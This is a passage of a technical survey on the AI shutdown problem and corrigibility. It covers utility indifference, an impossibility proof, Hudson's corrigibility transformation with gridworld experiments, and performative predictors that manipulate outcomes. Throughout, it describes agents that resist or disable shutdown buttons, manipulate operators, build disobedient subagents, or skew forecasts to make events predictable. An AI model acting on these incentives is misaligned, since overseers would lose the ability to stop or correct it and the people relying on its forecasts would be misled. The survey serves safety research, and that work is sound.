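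In the 2010 design, the adjusted utility after X=1 differs from u only by a constant, so the AI pursues u again and has a reason to save itself. If the explosives took a minute to go off after the measurement, it would spend that minute trying to disarm them. Armstrong described indifference as a one-off procedure, and with explosives it works only if the AI has no time to act before they go off. In Fallenstein's version, the agent has switched from u to v by then, so it doesn't have this reason to resist.

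### An impossibility result

A better formula would keep the agent indifferent to the button and also stop it from making absurd bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023) proves that natural statements of these two aims conflict. Both statements concern a utility function U and an event P, such as a shutdown.

Under the "sane pure bets" condition, if two actions make P equally likely, the agent must prefer the one with the higher expected U. Under the "weak indifference" condition, if one action has a higher expected U than another both given that P happens and given that it doesn't, the agent must prefer that action, even if the other makes the better of the two cases more likely. An agent that violates weak indifference may be willing to lose some U just to change the probability of P.

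In the proof, Northland and Southland are at war and exactly one will win. The agent should not care which. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is an eloquent pacifist who tries to persuade the king he visits to surrender, so that king's country wins with probability only 0.1. He also charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
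|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose the courier is going to Northland. The sane pure bets condition requires the agent to bet on Southland, because 0.8 is more than 0.1 and the bet doesn't affect the war. But sending the courier to Southland with the same bet saves the fee, which pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer that. With the courier going to Southland, the sane pure bets condition requires a bet on Northland instead. Weak indifference then requires the agent to prefer sending that bet to Northland, again to save the fee. This is the plan the agent started with, so its preferences form a cycle.

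The same construction works for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes, so no agent can satisfy both conditions in every situation without circular preferences. The shutdown problem may still be solvable, but any solution must violate at least one of the conditions somewhere. Audere recommends looking for designs that do so in clear, limited ways, instead of proposing formulas and discovering later that they fail. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) later proved three related theorems, which suggest that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

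The formula in *Corrigibility* satisfies weak indifference with respect to a button press, so an agent that uses it will not always make sane bets. In Audere's example, the agent wants paperclips and is offered a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. It accepts the bet no matter how likely a press is.

Fallenstein's version violates both conditions once somebody offers a bet on x. If a press is certain whether or not the agent bets, it prefers the losing bet to no bet, which violates the sane pure bets condition. Suppose the agent has made the bet and can give up 1 point to raise the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.99. Doing so leaves it 1 point worse off on average whether or not somebody presses. But its own valuation rises from about 10 to about 988, so it gives up the point, which violates weak indifference.

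It is less clear that a good design should satisfy either condition. A commenter under *An Impossibility Proof* described an AI meant to improve human intelligence. It could run careful studies, or release a virus that makes people cleverer but also too fond of the AI to want to switch it off. Both plans leave almost no chance of a shutdown, and the virus works faster, so an AI that satisfies the sane pure bets condition would prefer the virus. The condition depends only on how likely a press is, not on whether the AI has manipulated the people who might press. Another commenter doubted weak indifference, since a shutdown can be evidence that things are going badly.

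There was a similar disagreement about the losing bet. One commenter proposed an AI that cares only about what happens while its switch is on, and found it acceptable that the AI would bet on the switch staying on. He argued that an AI with a shutdown button shouldn't plan to secure good outcomes for itself after the button is pressed. Audere answered that such an AI would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button, and that anyone who offered it the right bets could make it lose any amount of utility.

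Both have a point. An agent that plans as if the signal will fail has to value things differently from the people around it, and a bet only turns that difference into money. A designer might accept an agent that only lost some points on the bet, if it didn't fight its off switch. But Fallenstein's agent also gains by getting the button pressed, and the design was supposed to remove that kind of incentive.

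Forbidding the agent to gamble would not be enough, because ordinary decisions can amount to the same bets. The commenter who gave the virus example also pointed out that building factories that would be expensive to wind down is effectively a bet that no shutdown will come, while sticking to work that can stop at any moment is a bet that one will. An agent that plans as if every press will fail would build the factories.

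## Commands that do not take effect: which alternative the agent plans for

An agent with Fallenstein's formula plans as if every button press will fail, so its behaviour depends on what it expects people to do after a failure. If they panic and switch the machine off some other way, as Christiano expected, the agent has a reason to care whether anybody presses the button.

Suppose the agent's work is worth 100 points if nobody presses the button. If somebody presses it and the signal fails, the operators pull out the power cable nine times in ten, and the average drops to 10. With a 0.1 chance of a press, the formula gives an ordinary day a value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 points. The agent can give up 1 point to distract the operators so that nobody presses the button. That leaves it with 99 points, so it distracts them.

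In his comment under Armstrong's post, Christiano recommended conditioning on reasonably likely events instead. If a button failed one time in ten, people would be used to it and would probably just press it again, but nobody wants an off switch that fails that often.

This problem is easy to overlook in a toy model. A forum commenter recently reinvented utility indifference, together with a known tweak that blocks the lottery exploit, using an example set in London. Bob earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he reaches Tower Bridge. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When she presses it, a device calculates how long Bob would take to reach each place from where he is and adjusts his pay to make up the difference. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, he gets an extra £10. The tweak is that the device starts from Bob's situation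 at the moment of the press, when any lottery is already over. Bob has no reason to influence the button, but he also won't spend even one extra minute to take a route that passes near both places.

The commenter thought this fully solved the narrow problem of switching between two goals. It works because the device only has to estimate a walk. Suppose Alice would run after Bob and delay him for an hour if she saw him still heading for the bridge after a press. If the device counts that hour, a press costs Bob £60, so he has a reason to keep Alice away from her button. If the device leaves the hour out, somebody has to specify how Alice would behave instead.

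By 2017 Armstrong had come to a similar view. He wrote that a world in which people try and fail to change an AI's utility would be odd, with people trying again, trying to shut the AI down, or panicking because something so improbable had happened. He wanted the AI to be indifferent between people choosing one utility function and choosing another, a comparison that involves no failed command.

### Two rare events that imitate a choice

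Armstrong and O'Rourke call one such design a causal counterfactual. The agent should pursue a reward R₁ if the button goes down and R₀ if it doesn't. Two rare, hidden events can control the button: Y₁ presses it automatically, and Y₀ blocks it. The agent earns R₁ if Y₁ happens, R₀ if Y₀ happens, and nothing if neither does, which is overwhelmingly likely.

The agent can see whether the button is up or down but not what put it there. If the button is down, Y₀ can't have happened, but Y₁ might have. The agent can then earn points only if Y₁ happened, so it pursues R₁. If the button is up, the same reasoning leads it to pursue R₀. (The worked example in the paper swaps the two events, but the formal definition requires this order.) In practice a person almost always decides whether the button goes down, and the agent follows that decision. It gains nothing by changing the person's mind, because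 pushing the button makes no difference in Y₀ or Y₁, the only cases where the agent can earn points.

The formal definition has four parts, which must hold for every history h:

Y₀ and Y₁ are unbiasable.

I_Y₁(h) ≤ min_π I_X^π(h), and I_Y₀(h) ≤ min_π (1 − I_X^π(h)).

I_Y₀(h) + I_Y₁(h) = c, where c is a constant.

R = I_Y₀ · R₀ + I_Y₁ · R₁.

The second part keeps the chance of an automatic press at or below the lowest chance of a press that the agent could bring about, and it treats blocking in the same way. If a press has become certain under every policy, the chance of Y₀ must therefore be zero, and the third part makes the chance of Y₁ equal to c. The reward is then c · R₁, and multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the agent maximises R₁. This is Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof, and the proof for R₀ is the same.

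The third part is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose a person presses 90% of the time, and Y₁ and Y₀ each have a one-in-a-million chance.

| What the agent knows | Chance of Y₁, per million | Chance of Y₀, per million | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The button is down | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 |
| The button is up | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The sum changes because a button that stays up is unexpected, which makes a hidden cause more likely. The designer could keep the sum at 2 by making an automatic press nine times as likely as a block, with a chance of 1.8 in a million for the press and 0.2 in a million for the block. But that works only while the person presses the button 90% of the time. If the agent persuades the person to press it half the time, the sum becomes 3.6 when the button is down and 0.4 when it is up.

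No other choice of numbers helps. Once the agent has seen the button, the chance of Y₁ must be c if the button is down and zero if it is up. Beforehand, the chance of Y₁ is therefore c times the chance of a press. Since Y₁ is unbiasable, no policy can change its chance, so no policy can change the chance of a press either. Taken literally, the definition covers only buttons that the agent cannot influence, and for those it would be enough to use R₁ as the reward after a press and R₀ otherwise.

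The designer can drop the constant sum and keep the rest. An agent that sees the button down then still pursues R₁, but it plans as if the hidden mechanism had pressed the button, so it infers nothing from the press about what anybody wanted.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also admit that if the two rare events are equally likely, the agent divides its preparations equally between them, even when it knows that the person wants to press. Half of its effort then goes into preparing for a world in which the person pushes the button and it doesn't move. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* adds that the agent will gather resources and put off important decisions until it has seen the button. The post uses a three-sided die in place of the two events and lets the designer weight the two utilities differently. The designer could match the weights to the actual chance of a press,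 but that chance depends on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the weights, so the designer would have to find weights that lead to the behaviour they assume.

### People who don't accept a jammed button

Fallenstein's agent also accepts absurd bets, and the post describes another problem, credited to Yudkowsky. If people push the button and it won't go down, they may resort to bombs. The agent cares about exactly the worlds in which the button jams, so it has a reason to prevent the bombing, for example by manipulating people psychologically.

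Suppose R₀ is 100 points if nobody interferes and 0 if people bomb the machine, and that people want to press the button 90% of the time. When Y₀ blocks the button, people who want to press it bomb the machine instead, so the agent can expect only 10 points. If it uses 5 points to convince people that a jammed button is nothing to worry about, it can expect 95. Talking them out of wanting to press would work just as well. The design was meant to make the agent indifferent to people's wishes, but it does so only if those wishes affect only the button.

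The post considers telling people not to use other means if the button fails, and calls this brittle and unrealistic. Following that instruction would also mean giving up the backup just when the main safeguard has failed.

*Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an AI of this type that ignores a hand moving towards its button and switches off only when it sees the button go down. It makes no serious effort to press the button itself, but if somebody leaves the button on the floor, it won't avoid standing on it. A commenter pointed out that an earlier post had already discussed the same solution and its problems, and the author replied that they had come up with it independently.

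### Judging an action by what people would have chosen

Armstrong's 2017 proposal, stratified indifference, uses no rare events. The AI doesn't yet know whether people will choose the utility function u or v, and it can influence the choice. Let ∅ be a default action, such as doing nothing. The value of any action a is

E_s(a) = P(u | ∅) · E_∅,u[u | a] + P(v | ∅) · E_∅,v[v | a].

P(u | ∅) is the chance that people would choose the utility function u if the AI took the default action. E_∅,u[u | a] is the average of u if the AI does a, taken over the circumstances where people would have chosen u by default. These circumstances include only facts that don't depend on the AI's action, such as whether a lottery ticket wins. If the AI changes people's minds, the formula still scores it by the utility function they would have chosen if it had taken the default action.

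Armstrong tests the formula on a lottery. People are equally likely to choose u or v, and the AI holds a ticket that wins with probability 0.1. After the choice, the AI can use the prize to raise the chosen utility to 1. Without the prize, u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5.

If the AI leaves people alone, it expects 0.1 when they choose u and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 when they choose v, for an average of 0.325. An AI without any form of indifference would force them to choose v. An AI with a compensatory term would arrange for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins. Its average when they choose u is then 1, and if the compensation matches that average, the AI expects 1 overall. Armstrong also considers compensation that offsets any change in the chance of each choice, but the AI can still expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 by rigging the choice.

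Stratified indifference scores the two plans case by case.

| Default choice | Ticket | Probability | Score if the AI leaves people alone | Score if it rigs the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | Wins | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| u | Loses | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| v | Wins | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v | Loses | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.325 | 0.3 |

Rigging the choice changes the score only when the ticket wins and people would have chosen v. In that case, the AI would make them choose u and spend the prize on u, leaving v at 0.5. Since 0.3 is less than 0.325, the AI does not rig the choice.

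Armstrong compares this with an action that raises u to 1 whatever happens, fixes v at 0.5, and separately lowers the chance that people choose u to 0.1. As with rigging, people then choose u one time in ten, u is worth 1 when they do, and v is worth 0.5 when they don't. But this action also raises u in the cases where people end up choosing v. Its stratified value is 0.75, so the AI takes it.

The formula's dependence on the default action causes a problem for an off switch. In the comments, jessicata pointed out that people would hardly ever shut down an AI that did nothing. If doing nothing is the default, the chance of a shutdown under the default is close to zero, so the formula gives shutting down almost no weight. In jessicata's example, people are either patient or impatient, and only impatient people would switch off an idle AI. The AI would try to find out which kind it was dealing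 with. If it concluded that they were patient, it would ignore the shutdown signal, even if they had sent it because of something the AI had just done. Armstrong confirmed that this matched his model.

He also noted that the AI has no particular incentive to preserve the mechanism people use to choose. Its aim is to learn what they would have chosen under the default, and a button press is useful only as evidence of that.

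### Fixing people's wishes, and an agent that tests them

*Stop button towards a causal solution* proposes intervening on people's wishes instead of on the button. The agent's score depends on two hypothetical cases. If people try to press the button, the agent scores well by shutting down when they do. If nobody ever tries, it scores well by pursuing its ordinary goal. The author would train it in some simulated worlds where people eventually want to stop it whatever it does, and in others where they never want to. Nobody in these worlds has to react to a jammed button. The agent can't scare people into pressing the button, because its behaviour doesn't affect their wishes. It also loses points if it locks the button away in a world where people want to stop it.

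A commenter objected that the agent doesn't know which kind of world it is in, and would gain a lot by finding out. Even though it couldn't change people's minds, it could frighten them as an experiment to see how they react. If they reached for the button, it would prepare to shut down. If they stayed calm, it could pursue its ordinary goal without preparing for a shutdown.

The author replied that the experiment would work only if training included some ordinary worlds, in which people react to what they see. In worlds where people's wishes are fixed in advance, the agent learns nothing by scaring them. The commenter thought the agent could still learn something if the wishes became fixed at an unknown time, since a lack of alarm would show that they were already fixed. After several revisions, the two arrived at an agent that treats people's wishes as a random process it cannot influence.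 The commenter couldn't find a quick way to break this version, but noticed that one could win money from such an agent by betting that people will want to stop it once it starts behaving in frightening ways.

The commenter's other objection under *Stop button* is that, after training, a capable agent would soon notice that real people's wishes, unlike those in training, respond to its behaviour. Neither of the cases that determine its score would then seem to apply. The commenter imagined that the agent might keep people away from the button while it waited for one of those cases to return.

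The causal counterfactual gives the agent less reason to run this experiment. Its rare events are unrelated to anyone's wishes, so the agent learns nothing about those events by scaring people. It can determine which reward to pursue from the position of the button.

### Predicting what would happen after a refusal

An agent that never plans for a command may also weaken people's ability to give one. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions under which utility indifference produces an agent that follows shutdown instructions and benefits its user. The agent's best plan for when no instruction comes must leave the user alert and able to stop the agent and any subagents it has built. The agent must also treat every instruction as possible and be able to avoid harm during a shutdown without losing any utility. Even under these conditions, Carey and Everitt prove only a weak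 form of obedience, and they warn that the agent may build subagents that don't obey, as in the crane example.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts from a command that the agent refuses, rather than one that fails. The paper covers updates in general, which are changes to an agent's goal that people send through channels the designer has designated, and shutdown is one kind of update. In Hudson's example, an agent on a grid must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request to reach its target. A button off the direct path disables the requests. Without further incentives, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusals, the agent takes a detour to the button. If the designer rewards shutdowns, the agent has a reason to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made.

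Hudson's construction first attaches a free choice to every action: the agent can accept or refuse any update that arrives while it acts. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to pay for a detour. A predictor then estimates how much total reward each action would bring under the original goal if the agent refused all updates. The agent receives this estimate as its reward as soon as it chooses the action, whether it accepts updates or refuses them, and gives no weight to later rewards. It also gets a small bonus δ for accepting:

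R_C(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

R_C(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse).

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, and Q is the predictor's estimate.

Suppose, as in one of Hudson's experiments, that the target is worth 32 points (less 5% for each step), the tile requests a shutdown 90% of the time, and there is a bonus of 8. Suppose also that the direct route takes 5 steps, the route past the button takes 9, and each route counts as a single action.

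| Route and choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Direct, accept | 2.5 | 32.8 |
| Past the button, refuse | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Past the button, accept | 20.2 | 28.2 |

Both agents go directly, but the original agent refuses and the transformed agent accepts. The transformed agent gets the bonus for choosing to accept, not for receiving an update, so it has no reason to trigger one. Because it has already received its reward by the time it acts, it also loses nothing if an update then changes its goal.

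Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original one until somebody requests an update. The proof covers any agent that doesn't value keeping its current goal as an end in itself. It also assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has, apart from some chance that no update takes place. Giving the reward before the action removes any gain from tampering with the goal or the predictor, since the tampering would come too late to affect the reward. An extension of the method penalises the agent for creating other agents that resist updates. Hudson assumes that the designer already has a list of the actions that create them, and leaves defining that list to future work.

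### The gridworld experiments

In the first experiment, the agent had to cross two tiles, each of which triggered a shutdown 90% of the time. Only one was a designated channel. The agent was supposed to accept a shutdown from that tile and disable the other with its button. Hudson trained each of five designs 64 times. When both tiles were active, the designs behaved as follows.

| Design | Accepted shutdown | Reached the target | Disabled the designated tile |
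|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.3% | 87.5% | 10.9% |
| 2 points for a shutdown | 6.3% | 85.9% | 10.9% |
| 128 points for a shutdown | 9.4% | 85.9% | 10.9% |
| No ability to refuse | 0.0% | 48.4% | 62.5% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 10.9% | 3.1% |

Since the tile sent a signal only 90% of the time, 89.1% is about as high as acceptance could go. The agent that couldn't refuse usually disabled the tile, as the theory predicts. Agents that could earn 128 points for a shutdown should have gone back over the tile until it triggered one, but they walked on to the target. They had evidently not found the best policy for their reward. Training for all five designs also began with examples in which the agent refused, which may have made refusal hard to unlearn. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what these small networks learned in 1,024 episodes than of what each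 reward would eventually produce.

The second experiment tested a change of goal. An agent earned a point for every fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. If it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit from then on. The agent with ordinary training picked supervised fruit freely and refused the updates. The agent that couldn't refuse avoided supervised fruit. Where fruit covered 60% of the tiles, it picked 0.33 supervised fruits on average, compared with 7.82 for the agent with ordinary training. It also picked fewer ripe fruits.

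When fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting updates did nearly as well as the transformation, with an acceptance rate of 96% compared with 98%. With fruit on only 20% of the tiles, the rate was 74% for the large reward and 95% for the transformation. Hudson attributes the gap to how rarely the agent came across the large reward during training. When the agent stood next to a ripe fruit, it often left the fruit alone and went looking for a supervised one.

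In a third test, Hudson described the transformed goal in the instructions to three language models, and the share of runs in which they disabled a monitor fell from 73% to 1%. The instructions told them to leave the monitor on, so the drop mainly shows that the models followed instructions.

### When a refusal has a price

The transformed agent still plans for something that won't happen. It accepts every update, but its predictor calculates outcomes as if the agent will refuse them all and keep its original goal. If somebody offered the agent a bet at terrible odds that it would still have that goal tomorrow, the predictor would count the bet as won. This is another form of the losing bet. For the same reason, the agent would build the factories that are expensive to wind down.

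Christiano's objection also applies here, because the agent can refuse without loss only if people let it. Suppose the operators pull out the power cable whenever the agent refuses a shutdown request. Going directly to the target and refusing any request is then worth only 2.5 points under the original goal, because nine times in ten the tile sends a request and the agent never reaches the target. The detour past the button is still worth 20.2, since no request arrives. With the bonus, the transformed agent gets 10.5 for the direct route and 28.2 for the detour. It therefore takes the detour and disables the shutdown tile, so no update arrives for it to accept.

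Hudson's theorem does not exclude this outcome. The theorem is about how the agent's choices compare with those it would make if its goal survived every designated update, and somebody pulling out a cable is not a designated update. Hudson warns that the designer must attach at least a small penalty to disrupting the update channel, because the agent is otherwise indifferent to disrupting it. In this example the agent already loses 4.6 points by taking the detour, and it accepts that loss to avoid the operators' reaction. The predictor can learn about that reaction only from cases where an update arrives and the agent refuses it. In the gridworlds, refusing a signal has no further consequences.

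## A tennis predictor that must not influence the matches

A system that only makes predictions can also influence events, because people respond to its predictions. Fallenstein, who added the random failure to the shutdown formula, illustrated this with a tennis player who is about to play ten matches. A predictor forecasts a win or a loss for each match and gets 1 point for every correct forecast. The player normally has a 0.75 chance of winning each match. But he looks at the forecasts after two matches, and if all ten are losses, he loses heart and loses the remaining eight.

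A forecast of ten wins earns 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 points on average. A forecast of ten losses earns 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 points from the first two matches and 8 from the rest, for a total of 8.5. No other forecast earns more than 7. A predictor that maximises its expected score therefore forecasts ten losses, even though each of its forecasts for the first two matches is probably wrong.

### The forecast enters the score twice

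Let p be the forecast and O the outcomes of the matches. The naive predictor maximises

E_p[score(p, O)].

The forecast appears in the subscript because the player reads it and it affects his chances, and inside the brackets because it is being scored. We can separate these two roles by having the player read a forecast q while the judge scores a forecast p. The expected score is then E_q[score(p, O)].

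| Forecast scored | Player reads ten losses | Player reads two wins, then eight losses | Player reads ten wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten losses | 8.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two wins, then eight losses | 9.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ten wins | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The naive predictor compares only the diagonal entries, where the player reads the same forecast that the judge scores. These entries are 8.5, 3.5 and 7.5, so it forecasts ten losses.

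Fallenstein's repair is to output a forecast p* that is best given the outcomes it itself produces:

E_p*[score(p*, O)] ≥ E_p*[score(p, O)] for every forecast p.

In the table, this means that an entry on the diagonal must be the largest in its column. The forecast of ten losses fails because a forecast of two wins and eight losses would score 9.5 against the same outcomes. That mixed forecast also fails, because a player who read it would play normally, and a forecast of ten wins would then score 7.5 to its 3.5. Every other forecast that includes both wins and losses fails for the same reason, so ten wins is the only one of the 1,024 possible forecasts that passes.

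### A predictor on the Moon

Fallenstein explains the condition with two machines. One is on Earth, where the player reads its forecast. The other is on the Moon, where it can observe the matches but not influence them. The Earth machine has the Moon machine's program, works out what the Moon machine will forecast, and outputs the same forecast.

The Moon machine uses causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what the choice causes. When it considers a different forecast, it assumes that the matches on Earth would go as before, so it can raise its score only by predicting them more accurately. If it expected the machine on Earth to forecast ten losses, it would forecast two wins and eight losses. The two machines would then disagree, so they can't both forecast ten losses. If the Moon machine reasoned instead that the machine on Earth would output whatever the Moon machine chose,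 it would be in the same position as the naive predictor.

Sometimes no forecast satisfies the condition. Suppose a player wins whenever the forecast says he will lose, and loses whenever it says he will win. Fallenstein therefore lets both machines choose their forecasts at random, independently but with the same probabilities. In this example, each machine would forecast a win half the time. The player then wins half the time, and the Moon machine is right half the time whatever it forecasts, so it can't do better by choosing differently.

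Suitable probabilities always exist, for the same reason that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But a solution need not be accurate. The contrary player responds to the forecast he reads, so the machine on Earth is wrong every time.

### Predictions that make themselves true

The condition rejects a forecast of ten losses only because the player plays two matches before he reads it. If he read it before the first match and lost heart at once, the forecast would be entirely correct. No other forecast could fit those outcomes better, so it would satisfy the condition. A forecast of ten wins would also satisfy it. Fallenstein suggests choosing arbitrarily between multiple solutions, for example by taking the first in alphabetical order. If 0 stands for a loss and 1 for a win, as in Fallenstein's notation, the first is the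 forecast of ten losses.

A commenter gave the example of somebody who asks the predictor whether he will take box A or box B, and then takes whichever box it names. Either answer satisfies the condition, whatever is in the boxes. The commenter argued that there is no natural "non-manipulative" answer here, because the predictor can't avoid determining the choice. He thought the tennis example had the same problem in a less blatant form, because a correct, non-manipulative prediction is undefined once the prediction influences the outcome. Fallenstein had not claimed that the condition was safe, and accepted that in many realistic cases the only solutions might be manipulative.

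People rarely follow predictions as reliably as the commenter's box-taker, but an arbitrary prediction can still make itself come true. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI system made the same prediction every time. When the system always predicted two boxes, participants adapted and its accuracy rose significantly. Its accuracy stayed roughly the same when it always predicted one. In the standard version of this game, a player who takes one box after a prediction of two gets nothing, so participants could have learned to take both from the payoffs alone.

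### Forecasts stated as probabilities

Fallenstein's predictor can only say "win" or "loss", but forecasters often give probabilities. A proper scoring rule is a formula for scoring them under which stating one's true expectation gives the best expected score, provided the prediction does not affect the outcome. One such rule counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and charges the forecaster the squared difference between this number and the forecast p. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

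q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures the forecaster's error, which is zero for an honest forecast. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when q is one half, and the forecaster normally can't change it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasters who can. In their model, an expert who reports p believes that the event then has probability f(p). The expert may be a person or an AI. A report is a fixed point, or self-fulfilling, if f(p) = p. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can rely on such a report even after everyone has reacted to it. The expected penalty is now

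(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)),

and the expert can lower it either by being accurate or by making the event easier to predict.

In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the squared penalty, these reports compare as follows with a report that a run is certain.

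| Report | Resulting probability of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best report is 100%. It is slightly wrong, but it makes a run so likely that the AI scores higher than it would with any honest report. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum version of the paper, warns that an AI would be dangerous if it optimised the world to be more predictable.

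Fallenstein's condition would rule out the report of 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper rule, a report is a fixed point exactly when no other report would score better against the probability that the original report produces. They also derive fixed points from an agent that uses causal decision theory and believes that its report doesn't cause the outcome, much like the machine on the Moon. But reports of 10%, 60% and 90% all meet the condition, so it doesn't protect the bank.

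### Why exaggeration pays

The bank's customers react strongly to the forecast, but a weak influence is enough to make an honest report suboptimal. Suppose the tennis player is encouraged by good forecasts, and his chance of winning a match is

f(p) = 0.75 + 0.2(p − 0.75).

The only fixed point is 75%, with an expected penalty of 0.1875. If the predictor reports 83.3% instead, the player's chance rises to 76.7% and the penalty falls to 0.1833. The predictor exaggerates by nearly 7 points to make the match slightly easier to predict.

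Near a fixed point, the error introduced by a small exaggeration adds only its square to the expected penalty, while the effect on predictability is larger because it grows in proportion to the exaggeration. The slope of the expected penalty at the fixed point is f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is how fast the true probability changes with the report. The predictor gains by moving its report up or down unless this slope is zero, which happens only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the probability is exactly one half.

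Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth, strictly proper rules. If one draws f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no report strictly between the extremes is both optimal and a fixed point.

They also bound the error. Let L be the most that the true probability can change per unit of change in the report, which is 0.2 for the tennis player. With two outcomes and the squared penalty, the error of the best report is at most L times the report's distance from 50%. For the report of 83.3%, this bound is 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067, which equals the predictor's actual error. If L is below 1, the best report differs from the fixed point by at most L/(1 − L) times the report's distance from 50%. Here that bound is 0.083, which also equals the actual difference.

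Simulations confirmed that these bounds are tight for two outcomes when L is at most 0.5. With five outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random linear functions f and found the best report for 948 of them. The average error, the distance between reported and resulting probabilities, was 0.100, and the average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. Errors depended somewhat more on the fixed point's location than on the strength of the influence. Real audiences may not respond linearly, so these figures mainly show that large errors can occur without unusual choices of f.

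### Changing the scoring rule

Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits, and had constructed a simple class of rules that avoid this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some scoring rule can keep the error on a yes-or-no question as small as desired. The stakes must then vary enormously with the probability. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, but a few cents when it is near one half.

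Even under this rule, the forecaster always prefers the fixed point with the highest or the lowest probability. In the bank example, it prefers 10% or 90%, depending on the direction in which the stakes increase. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given limit on influence.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove a broader negative result. If forecasts may influence events in any way, an ordinary scoring rule will in some cases give an incorrect forecast a higher score on average than any correct one. The only exceptions are rules that always give the same score, which provide no incentive to be correct. One of their remedies is to penalize the forecaster only for the error, (p − f(p))², and drop the term for unpredictability.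 The newspaper's AI would then gain nothing by making a run more likely.

Nobody can observe f(p) directly, but one can estimate the error if the same forecast applies to several similar events. If the event happens in a share m of n cases, the estimate is

(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The subtracted part corrects for chance variation in m, so the estimate is right on average for any n of at least 2. A sports association, for example, could use this estimate if it showed the same forecast to many players, but it can't be used for a single bank run. The penalty is also zero at any fixed point, so the AI would be indifferent between causing a run with a probability of 90% and keeping that probability at 10%.

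### How training picks an answer

*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, describes some ordinary training methods that lead to fixed points without such a formula. These methods adjust a forecast to fit the outcomes that followed it, without accounting for the forecast's effect on those outcomes. In the simplest version, each new forecast is the probability that resulted from the previous one. For the encouraged tennis player, a first forecast of 50% leads to 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, approaching 75%.

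In the bank example, the forecast falls to 10% if it starts at 55% and rises to 90% if it starts at 65%. The method does not favor a run, but the starting forecast determines whether one is likely. Oesterheld and colleagues add that other methods, such as trying many forecasts and keeping those with the best scores, restore the incentive to manipulate. Even a method with the right incentives might produce a model that pursues something else after training.

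*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people set the criteria for this choice. It suggests training a predictor on a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for the effects of its published predictions. The predictor can estimate how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper published a given forecast. Separate code that people can audit then looks for forecasts that would be accurate once published. If there are several, the code chooses among them by explicit criteria, such as safety. For the bank, it could choose 10%. This approach accepts the commenter's point that a prediction can't avoid influencing such cases, and makes somebody responsible for the influence.

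If no forecast would come true, the code can publish one that misses by about as little as possible. That can lead to a much worse outcome for a slightly smaller error. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing is certain to prevent the outbreak, which is otherwise certain to happen. The forecast with the smallest error is 50%, which leads to an outbreak and is therefore off by 50 points. A forecast of 51% would prevent the outbreak, but it would be off by 51 points.

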